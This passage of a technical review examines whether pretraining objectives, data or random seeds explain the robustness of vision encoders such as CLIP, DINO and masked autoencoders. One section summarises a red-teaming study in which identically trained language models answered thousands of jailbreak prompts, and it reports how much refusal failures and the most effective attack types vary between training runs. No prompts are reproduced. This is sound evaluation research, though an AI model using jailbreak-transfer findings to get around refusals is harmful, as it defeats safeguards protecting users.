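DINOv2 may be more stable than CLIP under JPEG compression because of its objective, or because it learned from different images. To credit the objective, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else fixed. Write $m(o, d, s, a, r)$ for a model's score on some safety metric, where $o$ is the objective, $d$ the data, $s$ the architecture, size and amount of training, $a$ the adaptation, and $r$ the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The effect of replacing objective $o_1$ with $o_2$ is

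$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_r\big[m(o_2, d, s, a, r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_r\big[m(o_1, d, s, a, r)\big].$$

Two downloaded models usually differ in $d$ and $s$ as well as $o$, and often in $a$ too, and there is only one run of each model to compare.

Published self-supervised models differ widely in size and training data. Englert and Dubbelman (2026) list the original settings in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*. The largest DINOv2 has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images, while a typical masked autoencoder has 304 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million. Both processed about two billion images in total, counting repeats, so the masked autoencoder processed each image about 1,600 times and DINOv2 about 14 times.

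Englert and Dubbelman then trained the same encoder with several objectives on the same videos, for 80,000 updates each. DINOv2's objective did best overall on tasks such as classification and depth estimation, but the study did not measure robustness. Giving every objective the same short schedule may also penalise masked autoencoders more than other methods, because in earlier work they were still improving after 1,600 passes over ImageNet. Englert and Dubbelman therefore limit their claims to this budget.

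Architecture and training details can change robustness even when the objective stays the same. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces the transformer in a CLIP-style model with a Mamba network. The Mamba model's average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 2.0 points higher than the best transformer's. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports a 2.4-point gain on ObjectNet from better-tuned augmentation while training on the same images and captions. Many differences that researchers credit to an objective are no larger than this.

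### Whether captions made CLIP robust

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between the standard test set and ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. Years of work on training algorithms had produced no such gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and the first models to achieve it had all learned from captions. The language was a plausible explanation, because a caption can mention the setting, the material or the fact that the image is a drawing, while a class label only assigns the image to one of 1,000 categories.

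CLIP differed from earlier models in other ways too. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

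To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels, so they traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They trained a CLIP model on these texts and an ordinary classifier on the class labels, using the same images and the same type of image encoder. The CLIP model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%, but on most of the shifted test sets both had roughly the same relationship between clean and shifted accuracy. Neither came close to the original CLIP's robustness. Training the new CLIP model with the original's text encoder as a starting point, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

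In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust. They took an encoder pretrained with SimCLR on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. For both models, average accuracy on the shifted sets was therefore about 53% of ImageNet accuracy.

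Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the gain either. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Models trained with contrastive and related methods on ImageNet images alone had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images account for almost all of CLIP's advantage. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on a wide variety of images without paying anyone to label them.

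The evidence against a direct effect of captions is strong for models of this size. The evidence that YFCC images are better than ImageNet images is somewhat weaker, because measuring clean accuracy on ImageNet can inflate the effective robustness of models trained on YFCC. The comparison between CLIP and SimCLR avoids this problem, since both learned from YFCC. But both models classified fewer than 40% of ImageNet images correctly, and these experiments would not detect an effect of captions that appears only with hundreds of millions of images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

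### Test-like images in the training data

If the images are responsible, CLIP may have seen pictures like those in the tests during training. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, is a hard test for a model trained on photographs, but the internet is full of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in its training data and 35% of those with no similar image.

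The researchers then removed the closest matches and retrained CLIP. With $\mathrm{sim}$ for the similarity of two images in the representation of an existing CLIP model, they deleted a training image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(t, x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} \mathrm{sim}(t, x').$$

A 2023 paper removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images from CLIP's training data, so that no test sketch had a closer match there than in ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.21% to 44.78%. An ImageNet model with the same clean accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. The paper concludes that CLIP's performance comes mainly from something other than close matches, perhaps the scale and diversity of its data.

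A later paper by the same five researchers and two new colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), undercut that conclusion. Removing sketches that resemble a particular test image leaves millions of other sketches in the data, from which a model can still learn what sketches look like. The paper estimated that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, or about 11 million images, were renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate renditions from natural photographs, and built a training set of 57 million images that contained almost only photographs. The table gives average accuracy for CLIP models trained on equally large datasets, using test sets from which images of the wrong type had been removed.

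| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random selection from the web collection | 36.99 | 39.58 |

CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. The random selection also contains more collages and other ambiguous images, but the second row shows that the renditions themselves make the difference. The relative loss was about the same for datasets of 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that more photographs would remove it.

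The model trained on photographs alone kept CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. CLIP's advantage therefore seems to have at least two sources. Its advantage on sketches and paintings comes largely from having trained on such pictures, while its advantage on new photographs comes from something else about the web images, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not identify. All of these models used CLIP's loss, so the experiments show how much the data can change robustness when the objective is fixed, but not how much another objective would gain from the same images.

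### Whether vision-language models lead at equal scale

Hesse and colleagues accept that test-like training images explain part of vision-language models' advantage but argue that language contributes too, because these models also beat others trained on similarly large datasets. Their best vision-language model, a version of SigLIP 2, had an accuracy of 0.87 on shifted images, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model trained without captions, a DINOv2 network.

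The same ranking contains evidence against this argument. Four CLIP models of the same size, ViT-L/14, scored between 0.80 and 0.85 depending on their training dataset. The weakest, trained on two billion images, was only 0.01 ahead of DINOv2. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 was among the 326 models but didn't make the top 15, which ended at 0.78, so it did no better than DINOv2 despite having nearly three times as many training images. Changing the dataset can therefore account for much of the gap that Hesse and colleagues attribute to language.

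The models also differ in how they classify images. DINOv2 used a linear head trained on ImageNet photographs, while most of the vision-language models used class vectors computed from text. A head trained only on photographs may rely on features that separate dogs from cats in photographs but not in sketches, even if the representation contains features that would work for both. The reply is a reasonable hypothesis, but the comparison doesn't hold data and adaptation fixed, so it is weak evidence for an effect of the objective.

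Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs, then fitted linear probes to both.

| Test set | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images of the same classes) | 82.8 | 86.0 |
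| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |

CLIP lost 12.8 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and DINO lost 12.9. On CIFAR-10.1, DINO lost less than CLIP. CLIP was 20.6 points better at telling car models apart, so the objective made a large difference to what the models could recognise, but it gave CLIP no advantage under these shifts. But neither shifted set contains sketches or paintings, and the models were trained on only 10 million images, a small fraction of what released CLIP models use. Liu and colleagues also report only one model for each objective.

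*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, suggests that the details of a contrastive objective can still matter on data from a new source. It keeps the encoders, data, augmentations and schedule fixed and changes only the target, which determines which texts each image should match. The new target improved results on familiar data and on two outside collections of X-rays. Some or all of the gain on the outside collections may therefore come from a better classifier rather than greater robustness.

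### Supervised, autoencoding and contrastive training on the same data

In theory, a pretraining objective should affect robustness to distribution shift. If two features predict a label equally well, a supervised network can reach a low loss by learning only one of them. An objective that requires more information about the image encourages the network to learn both, and the second may still predict the label when the first no longer does.

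*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) tested this with one supervised method, three self-supervised ones including SimCLR, and four autoencoders, which compress an image into a vector and reconstruct the image from it. All the methods used the same images and augmentations, and the researchers averaged the results over several seeds. In an artificial test, each training image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane. The test images paired them at random, and the model had to identify the vehicle.

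The researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear head on a few images with random pairings. The self-supervised encoders averaged 86.1%, the autoencoders 79.9% and the supervised encoder 51.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The supervised encoder had not kept information about the vehicle in a form a linear head could use.

The advantage disappears if the head learns from the original training images. Self-supervised accuracy then falls by 34.8 points to 51.3%, because the head relies on the digit even though the representation also encodes the vehicle. A developer with no examples from the new setting would therefore gain almost nothing from the better representation.

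The results on real data were less one-sided. On Camelyon17, models detect cancer in tissue slides from a new hospital, and on FMoW, they identify the type of building or land in a satellite photograph. The FMoW figures below are accuracies on the worst-performing group.

| Objective | Camelyon17, head trained on new data (%) | Camelyon17, head trained on old data (%) | FMoW, head trained on new data (%) | FMoW, head trained on old data (%) |
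|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 86.8 | 79.4 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Self-supervised | 89.8 | 81.0 | 29.6 | 22.3 |
| Autoencoders | 86.9 | 55.2 | 22.8 | 15.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that unsupervised representations are more robust, partly because their accuracy drops less from old to new data. On FMoW, the supervised model's accuracy fell 37.7 points, from 73.3% to 35.6%, while that of the self-supervised models fell 9.1 points, from 38.7% to 29.6%. The supervised model was still more accurate after the shift. On the slides, SimCLR scored 92.7%, while SimSiam, also self-supervised, scored 86.7%, slightly below supervised training. The 6-point gap between these two methods is twice the average gap between self-supervised and supervised training.

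The results fit the theory better when the researchers chose the training slides so that the hospital predicted the label perfectly. Supervised accuracy then fell to 73.4%, compared with 80.9% for self-supervised training and 83.1% for autoencoders. The choice of objective seems to matter most when the training data contain a strong shortcut and the developer has some data without it.

### Differences between identical training runs

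On the tissue slides, Shi and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds, and runs of the same method typically differed by one or two points. Large pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat, so most safety evaluations test a single checkpoint, one saved set of weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much variation between runs affects refusals.

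The experiment started from 75 published language models with 1 billion parameters each. These covered 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing, filtering and mixing the pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. All the models had the same objective, next-token prediction, and the same number of training tokens. Each was then put through the same safety post-training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. These prompts are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. An automatic judge identified which responses were refusals.

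For each model, this produces a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates. The researchers computed the correlation $r_{ab}$ between the lists of models $a$ and $b$. Since 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The correction

$$r^{*}_{ab} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

removes this sampling noise, where $\rho_a$ is the reliability of model $a$'s list, estimated by comparing one half of its responses with the other.

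| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Even unrelated models largely agree, because they all tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. The remaining variation depends mostly on the individual run. A model's non-refusal rates on 50 random prompts were enough to identify its pretraining run among all 75 in 98% of cases.

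Fixing the seed does not eliminate variation between runs. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and data order identical. Models from these repeats had a mean correlation of 0.844 with one another and with models from the original run. This was much closer to the correlation between models from different seeds than to the correlation between models from the same run. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences that result can grow over a long training run.

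The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed, measured by their average non-refusal rates. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. This differs from the correlation result but doesn't contradict it, because a correlation ignores the overall failure rate. Two models can each fail on 30% of prompts and still fail on different ones. The ranking of the three causes is uncertain, since the 95% interval is 12 to 70% for the data and 16 to 59% for the run.

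The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The difference between shared and separate runs still remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses, and it also appeared with other safety data and in models of 150 and 300 million parameters. Nobody has tested it in models much larger than 1 billion parameters. The pattern may not hold for other measures. In earlier work on BERT, which Chang and colleagues cite, changing the pretraining seed affected task predictions less than changing the fine-tuning seed, although the pretraining seed did affect measures of bias.

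### What one checkpoint can support

A test of one checkpoint is good evidence about that checkpoint, which is what a company deploying it needs, but much weaker evidence about the method that produced it. The most effective of 91 attack types on one model remained the most effective in 67% of cases after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A developer who retrains a model, even on the same data, therefore needs to repeat the security tests.

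Comparisons of average rates are also fragile. A single model's rate typically lies $\sigma = 3.44$ percentage points from the average for its recipe, while the recipes' own averages have a standard deviation of $\tau = 3.5$ points. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the probability that one model from each of two recipes puts them in the wrong order is

$$P = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma}{\tau} \approx 0.25.$$

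Chang and colleagues measured 23.4%. With three pretraining runs per recipe, $\sigma$ falls to 1.99 points, and the formula still predicts an error in about one comparison in six.

These models all share one objective, so the study doesn't show how much a change of objective would matter. It does show how much noise such a comparison might contain. For a difference $\Delta$ between two methods to be at least twice its standard error, each method needs about

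$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. With $\sigma = 3.44$, that means four runs per method for a difference of 5 points and 24 for a difference of 2 points. The same applies to studies that deliberately change pretraining data to make a language model safer. Image encoders and other metrics will have a different $\sigma$, which researchers can estimate only by repeating runs. The half-point difference between CLIP and DINO on ImageNetV2 could easily be chance, whereas the loss of over 20 points on renditions is far too large for that explanation.

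Repeating pretraining runs at the size of deployed models takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs of 7-billion-parameter models that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, 24 runs would take about 360,000 GPU-hours for each objective.

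## What an objective keeps and discards, and whether that can be set per task

When CLIP and DINO were trained on the same images, CLIP was much better at telling car models apart but no better under distribution shift. The effects are uneven because an objective determines which differences between inputs the representation has to record. If the encoder discards a difference, the head can neither use it nor be misled by it.

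### What contrastive training discards

Under the contrastive loss InfoNCE, the best score for a pair is a ratio of probabilities. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, show that the loss is lowest when the similarity of two views $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

$$K(a,b) = \frac{p_{\text{pair}}(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}, \qquad p_{\text{pair}}(a,b)=\sum_x p(x)\,p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid x).$$

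Here, similarity is the exponential term in the loss, $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the augmentations turn photograph $x$ into view $a$, and $p_{\text{pair}}$ is the probability of drawing the two views as a positive pair. The optimum depends only on how likely two inputs are to be views of the same photograph.

Suppose a view consists of a shape $s$ and a colour $c$, and the augmentation replaces the colour with a random one from a distribution $q$, whatever the photograph. Then $p(a\mid x) = p(s\mid x)\,q(c)$, and the colour terms cancel:

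$$K(a,b) = \frac{q(c_a)\,q(c_b)\,p_{\text{pair}}(s_a,s_b)}{p(s_a)\,q(c_a)\,p(s_b)\,q(c_b)} = \frac{p_{\text{pair}}(s_a,s_b)}{p(s_a)\,p(s_b)}.$$

Colour doesn't affect the best similarity, so recording it doesn't lower the contrastive loss and can even raise it. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves that replacing the vectors of all views of a photograph with their average can only lower this loss.

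Real augmentations leave some of the original colour in place, so the invariance is a matter of degree. Johnson and colleagues break the optimum down into features $f_i$, each with variance 1, that differ in how well they survive augmentation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i(a)-f_i(b))^2\big] = 2-2\lambda_i.$$

A feature with $\lambda_i = 1$ is the same in every view of a photograph, and one with $\lambda_i = 0$ differs as much between two views of one photograph as between two random photographs. If the representation has room for only $d$ features, the best ones for linear heads are those with the highest $\lambda_i$, provided that the labels of later tasks rarely change between views. If each view is turned grey with probability 0.2, at least one view is grey in $1-0.8^2 = 36\%$ of pairs, which lowers $\lambda_i$ for every colour feature but not for shape features.

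The encoder usually retains more than this theory suggests, because the loss applies to the projected vector $z$, while developers keep the earlier vector $h$. The loss also does not determine how the encoder arranges what it keeps. If no view of one photograph could also be a view of another, two photographs can swap vectors without changing the loss, so the vector for a dog could end up among those for cats. The 2022 paper concludes that an encoder can achieve a perfect contrastive loss and still produce useless features, so useful features must also depend on the architecture and training procedure.

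### What the other objectives keep

A masked autoencoder minimises squared error, so its best prediction for a hidden pixel is the average value of that pixel given the visible patches. Any feature that improves this prediction is worth keeping, including colour and fine texture, and features that explain more pixel variation reduce the loss more. The colour of a large wall therefore affects the loss more than a hairline crack in it, even if an inspector cares only about the crack.

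Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, found a matching difference in trained networks. Contrastive transformers relied more on low frequencies, which carry the shapes of objects, and masked models more on high frequencies, which carry texture. Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, so masked models should be more vulnerable to them. The fine-tuned models in Hesse and colleagues' comparison only partly fit this prediction. On corrupted images, DINO kept more of its accuracy than the masked autoencoder, which still did better than the supervised model.

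For image-text matching, the ideal score has the same form as $K$, with a caption in place of the second view. If each caption is as likely for one image as for another, the two images have the same ideal scores. CLIP's training objective therefore rewards separating car models, which people name in captions, but gives little reward for recording a faint discoloration that nobody mentions.

None of these objectives directly limits the effect of small worst-case changes. They average over random crops, masks or captions, while adversarial accuracy depends on the single most harmful change within the perturbation limit. An encoder can be very stable under random noise and still fail under attack. For a linear score $w\cdot x$ on an image with $d = 224\times224\times3 = 150{,}528$ pixel values and weights of equal size $|w|$, adding or subtracting $\epsilon$ at random at every value typically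 moves the score by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,|w|$. An attacker who picks each sign to match the weight moves it by $\epsilon d\,|w|$, which is $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$ times as much.

### Colour jitter as a worked example

Colour jitter, the usual colour augmentation, randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. If a railway signal has a single lamp that shows red or green, strong jitter produces reddish and greenish views of the same lamp, and the loss is lower when the encoder $f$ gives them the same vector. In the extreme case $f(\text{red}) = f(\text{green})$, and no head can distinguish stop from go. Nor could a head detect a skin lesion that differs from healthy skin only in colour.

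The same invariance helps a model recognise cars under street lamps. Colour jitter may therefore raise accuracy under new lighting but lower the AUROC of a detector that has to notice discoloured skin or spoiled fruit.

The benefit under new lighting is smaller than this argument suggests. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, compared ordinary jitter with one that imitates real light sources. Their method draws a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, computes the colour of the light that a glowing body at that temperature would emit, and multiplies the image's red, green and blue values by it:

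$$I'_k = \rho_k\, I_k, \qquad k \in \{R, G, B\}.$$

It then varies brightness and contrast. The multiplication can dim a red lamp or make a white wall look blue, but it can't turn pure red into green.

The researchers pretrained encoders on ImageNet with each kind of jitter, trained linear probes on vegetables and fruit or on bird species under white light, and tested them under other lights. With the realistic jitter, accuracy was nearly constant from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin. With ordinary jitter, it fell as the light moved away from white, even though ordinary jitter covers a far wider range of colours. A developer who wants a system to work under different lamps would therefore do better to use jitter that imitates those lamps, which also preserves more of the colour information that other tasks need.

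Concatenating the two encoders' vectors gave the best results under every lighting condition and beat ordinary jitter by more than five points on several classification tasks. This requires a second encoder and doubles the length of the vector.

### Which encoders suit which safety task

If objectives keep different information, their ranking should depend on the task. Detecting AI-generated pictures is a good test, because the evidence may lie in details that have nothing to do with what a picture shows. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, froze eight encoders, trained the same small classifier on each, and tested them on pictures from five image generators absent from the training data. These are the results for six of them:

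| Encoder | Pretraining target | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Agreement between views, plus hidden patches | 98.8 |
| DINOv2 | Agreement between views, plus hidden patches | 94.7 |
| CLIP | Captions | 88.1 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 86.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | Pixels of hidden patches | 84.7 |
| I-JEPA | Vectors of hidden patches | 71.9 |

The masked autoencoder's low score is surprising if its objective preserves pixel detail. It may score low because the finest traces differ between generators, so a classifier that relies on them fails on a new one. DINOv3's pretraining augmentations include blur and rescaling, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the model's stability under these changes helps their finished detector withstand them. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it by retraining without those augmentations.

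The comparison holds the classifier and its training data fixed, but not the pretraining data. DINOv3 learned from Instagram images, some of which may be AI-generated, while the standard masked autoencoder learned from ImageNet, which is older than these generators. Although DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar objectives, their scores differ by 4.1 points, more than the gap between CLIP and the masked autoencoder. Images from the five generators were also fairly easy to detect with DINOv3. On Chameleon, a separately collected set of real and generated images, the same frozen encoder scored only 79.9%.

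An anomaly detector is trained only on normal examples and then used to find defects, such as a scratch on a metal nut. Dinomaly2, described in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), trains a decoder to reproduce a frozen encoder's features for normal products. The decoder has not learned to reproduce the features of a scratch, so a large error indicates a defect. The paper compares encoders by their AUROC on 15 categories of industrial products and materials. With the first version of the method and images 224 pixels wide, the AUROC was 97.25% for the masked autoencoder, 97.65% for a supervised transformer, 99.20% for DINO and 99.26% for DINOv2.

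Guo and colleagues also report that this AUROC correlates strongly with the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet ($R^2 = 0.91$, meaning that one accounts for 91% of the variation in the other). On this view, finding defects requires no special objective, and a developer can choose the encoder with the highest probe accuracy.

Their published scores support this less firmly. Eight of the encoders tested at 224 pixels have a listed ImageNet accuracy, and a linear fit gives an $R^2$ of only 0.54. Without the masked autoencoder, which is lowest on both measures, $R^2$ falls to 0.09. BEiTv2 and D-iGPT, two masked models trained to predict CLIP-derived targets, have almost equal ImageNet accuracy (80.1% and 80.5%) but scored 97.70% and 99.21% on defects. At higher resolution, seven encoders give an $R^2$ of 0.74, but the three with the highest scores were also the only ones pretrained at high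 resolution. ImageNet accuracy is therefore reasonable for ruling out weak encoders but a poor guide for choosing among good ones.

Dutta and colleagues ran a small experiment on occlusion, where something covers part of the image. They trained one masked autoencoder, one I-JEPA and one BYOL, a self-distillation method in which a student network predicts a teacher network's vector for another view. I-JEPA scored 0.788 on occlusion, BYOL 0.750 and the masked autoencoder 0.550. I-JEPA's lead makes sense because its training task is to predict hidden regions from visible ones. But its lead over BYOL is smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 0.045, and the paper doesn't name the dataset or give a formula for the score.

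The masked autoencoder's low score is also hard to interpret. Its vectors for different augmented views had a similarity of exactly 1.000, with no variation. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to pixel reconstruction, but an encoder that preserves pixels should respond when an augmentation changes them. A network that gives nearly the same vector to every image would also produce this result, so the model may not have trained properly.

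I-JEPA ranked first in the small occlusion test and last among the six encoders in the table on AI-generated pictures, but the occlusion result is too weak to show that the ranking reverses between tasks. The DINO family did well on both generated pictures and defects, and the masked autoencoder did poorly on both. This consistency supports the idea that some frozen encoders are more useful in general more than it supports the idea that each safety task needs its own objective.

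### A separate subspace for each augmentation

The evidence for a conflict is clearer when researchers vary one invariance at a time. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) added rotation to the augmentations used to train MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR. Without rotation, a linear probe on MoCo's representation could identify which of four orientations an image had 61.1% of the time. Adding rotation lowered this to 43.3% (chance is 25%) and also lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 81.0% to 79.4%.

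Their alternative, leave-one-out contrastive learning or LooC, keeps both kinds of information in one encoder. With rotation and colour as the augmentations, it works as follows:

1. Make a first view of a photograph, say turned by 90 degrees and tinted blue.
2. Make three more views. One has the same turn and a new tint, one has the same tint and a new turn, and one has a new turn and a new tint.
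3. Pass all the views through a shared encoder, then through three heads, each of which produces vectors in its own subspace.
4. In the rotation subspace, pull the first view towards the view with the same turn and push it away from the other two. In the colour subspace, do the same with the view that has the same tint. In the third subspace, pull it towards the view in which both differ.

For $n$ augmentations, write $z_i$ for the first view in subspace $i$ and $z_i^{(j)}$ for the view that shares only augmentation $j$ with it, where $j=0$ means that it shares none. The loss in that subspace is

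$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=0}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{(j)}/\tau)+\sum_{k}\exp(z_i\cdot z_{i,k}^{-}/\tau)},$$

where the $z_{i,k}^-$ come from other photographs. In the rotation subspace, the matching view has a different tint, so colour is no help, and the views to avoid show the same object, so the network has to record the rotation. The shared encoder must keep both. With rotation added in this way, the probe recognised the turn in 65.2% of cases.

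Xiao and colleagues tested safety metrics by training linear heads on clean photographs and measuring accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles, and on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images. Their augmentations also included texture randomisation, which replaces an image's surface patterns. LooC uses the shared representation, while LooC++ joins the vectors from all the subspaces.

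| Method | Added augmentation | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | None | 29.2 | 48.2 | 81.0 |
| LooC | Rotation | 34.2 | 42.7 | 80.2 |
| LooC | Texture | 30.1 | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| LooC | Both | 33.3 | 46.5 | 79.4 |
| LooC++ | Both | 32.6 | 48.8 | 82.1 |

Rotation raised accuracy under distribution shift by 5.0 points and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 5.5. Texture randomisation mostly helped on corrupted images. LooC++, which used both, beat MoCo on all three measures, but it gained only 0.6 points on corrupted images, compared with 3.1 for LooC with texture randomisation alone.

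Separating the subspaces mainly preserved information for other tasks and did not itself improve corruption accuracy. Plain MoCo with colour, rotation and texture augmentations together scored 47.4% on ImageNet-C, compared with 45.4% for LooC. With several heads, MoCo scored 48.3% and LooC++ 48.0%.

### Invariance as a setting

LooC keeps everything, and the head selects what to use. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2023) instead makes invariance an input to the encoder. The encoder $h(x; i)$ takes an image $x$ and a vector $i$ with one entry for each augmentation or group of augmentations, where 1 means invariance and 0 means sensitivity. For each pretraining batch, the method draws a random vector of zeros and ones, applies only the augmentations marked 1, and computes the usual contrastive loss, so the encoder learns many sets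 of invariances in one training run.

In the ResNet version, small extra networks turn $i$ into the weights of the main network. In the transformer version, $i$ becomes an additional token beside the image patches. For a new task $t$ with $n$ labelled examples, the developer freezes all of this and fits only a linear head $\Phi$ and the vector $i$:

$$\min_{i,\,\Phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(\Phi\, h(x_j; i),\, y_j\big), \qquad i \in [0,1]^K.$$

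The entries can now take any value between 0 and 1, and the invariance changes smoothly with them.

The setting measurably changes the image vectors. In the ResNet version, the cosine similarity between an image's vector and that of its greyscale copy was 0.82 with the setting for appearance changes and 0.35 with the setting for spatial changes. For a mirrored copy, the figures were 0.48 and 0.75 respectively. Tasks that depend on position benefited most. On CelebA, where the model locates facial features, $R^2$ rose from 61.0% with ordinary MoCo to 82.0%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.6% to 81.3%. The average over ten tasks was 72.7%, compared with 67.8% for ordinary MoCo and 71.5% for fine-tuning in the same amount of time. With a transformer, such fine-tuning did slightly better, averaging 74.1% against 73.7%.

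The settings learned in training don't always match intuition. For flower recognition, the ResNet version learned almost full invariance to both appearance and spatial changes, even though the task is a standard example of one that needs colour, and it was 1.1 points less accurate than ordinary MoCo. The method may have missed a better setting, or the encoder may retain enough colour even at full invariance.

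Chavhan and colleagues measured only accuracy and $R^2$ on ordinary test data, including tasks with few labels and some audio tasks. They also proved a bound on test error, to which the choice of $i$ adds little because $i$ has few possible settings. The bound assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it does not cover data from a new camera or an attack.

### Invariance from examples

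*In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes even the small amount of training that sets the vector $i$. Its method, ContextSSL, works like few-shot prompting in a language model. A transformer reads a series of examples $(x_k, a_k, y_k)$, each with an image, the parameters of a change, and the changed image. Its weights stay the same whether or not the examples include the rotation angles. If they do, the model produces representations that are sensitive to rotation. If the angles are left out, by setting $a_k$ to zero, the model can match $x_k$ and $y_k$ only by ignoring the rotation.

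During pretraining, the model could recognise matching pairs from the preceding examples without properly processing the images, so the researchers hid a random 90% of the earlier pairs. The model could also ignore $a_k$ and become invariant to everything, so they added a second loss for predicting the parameters of the change.

Without examples, the representation predicted changes in computer-generated pictures of 3D objects with an $R^2$ of about 0.73 for rotation and 0.91 for colour, compared with 0.51 and 0.15 for SimCLR. After 126 examples about rotation, the $R^2$ for colour fell to 0.05 and that for rotation rose slightly to 0.74. After 126 examples about colour, rotation fell to 0.34 and colour rose to 0.99. This flexibility lowered object classification accuracy by about five points, to 80.4% from SimCLR's 85.3%.

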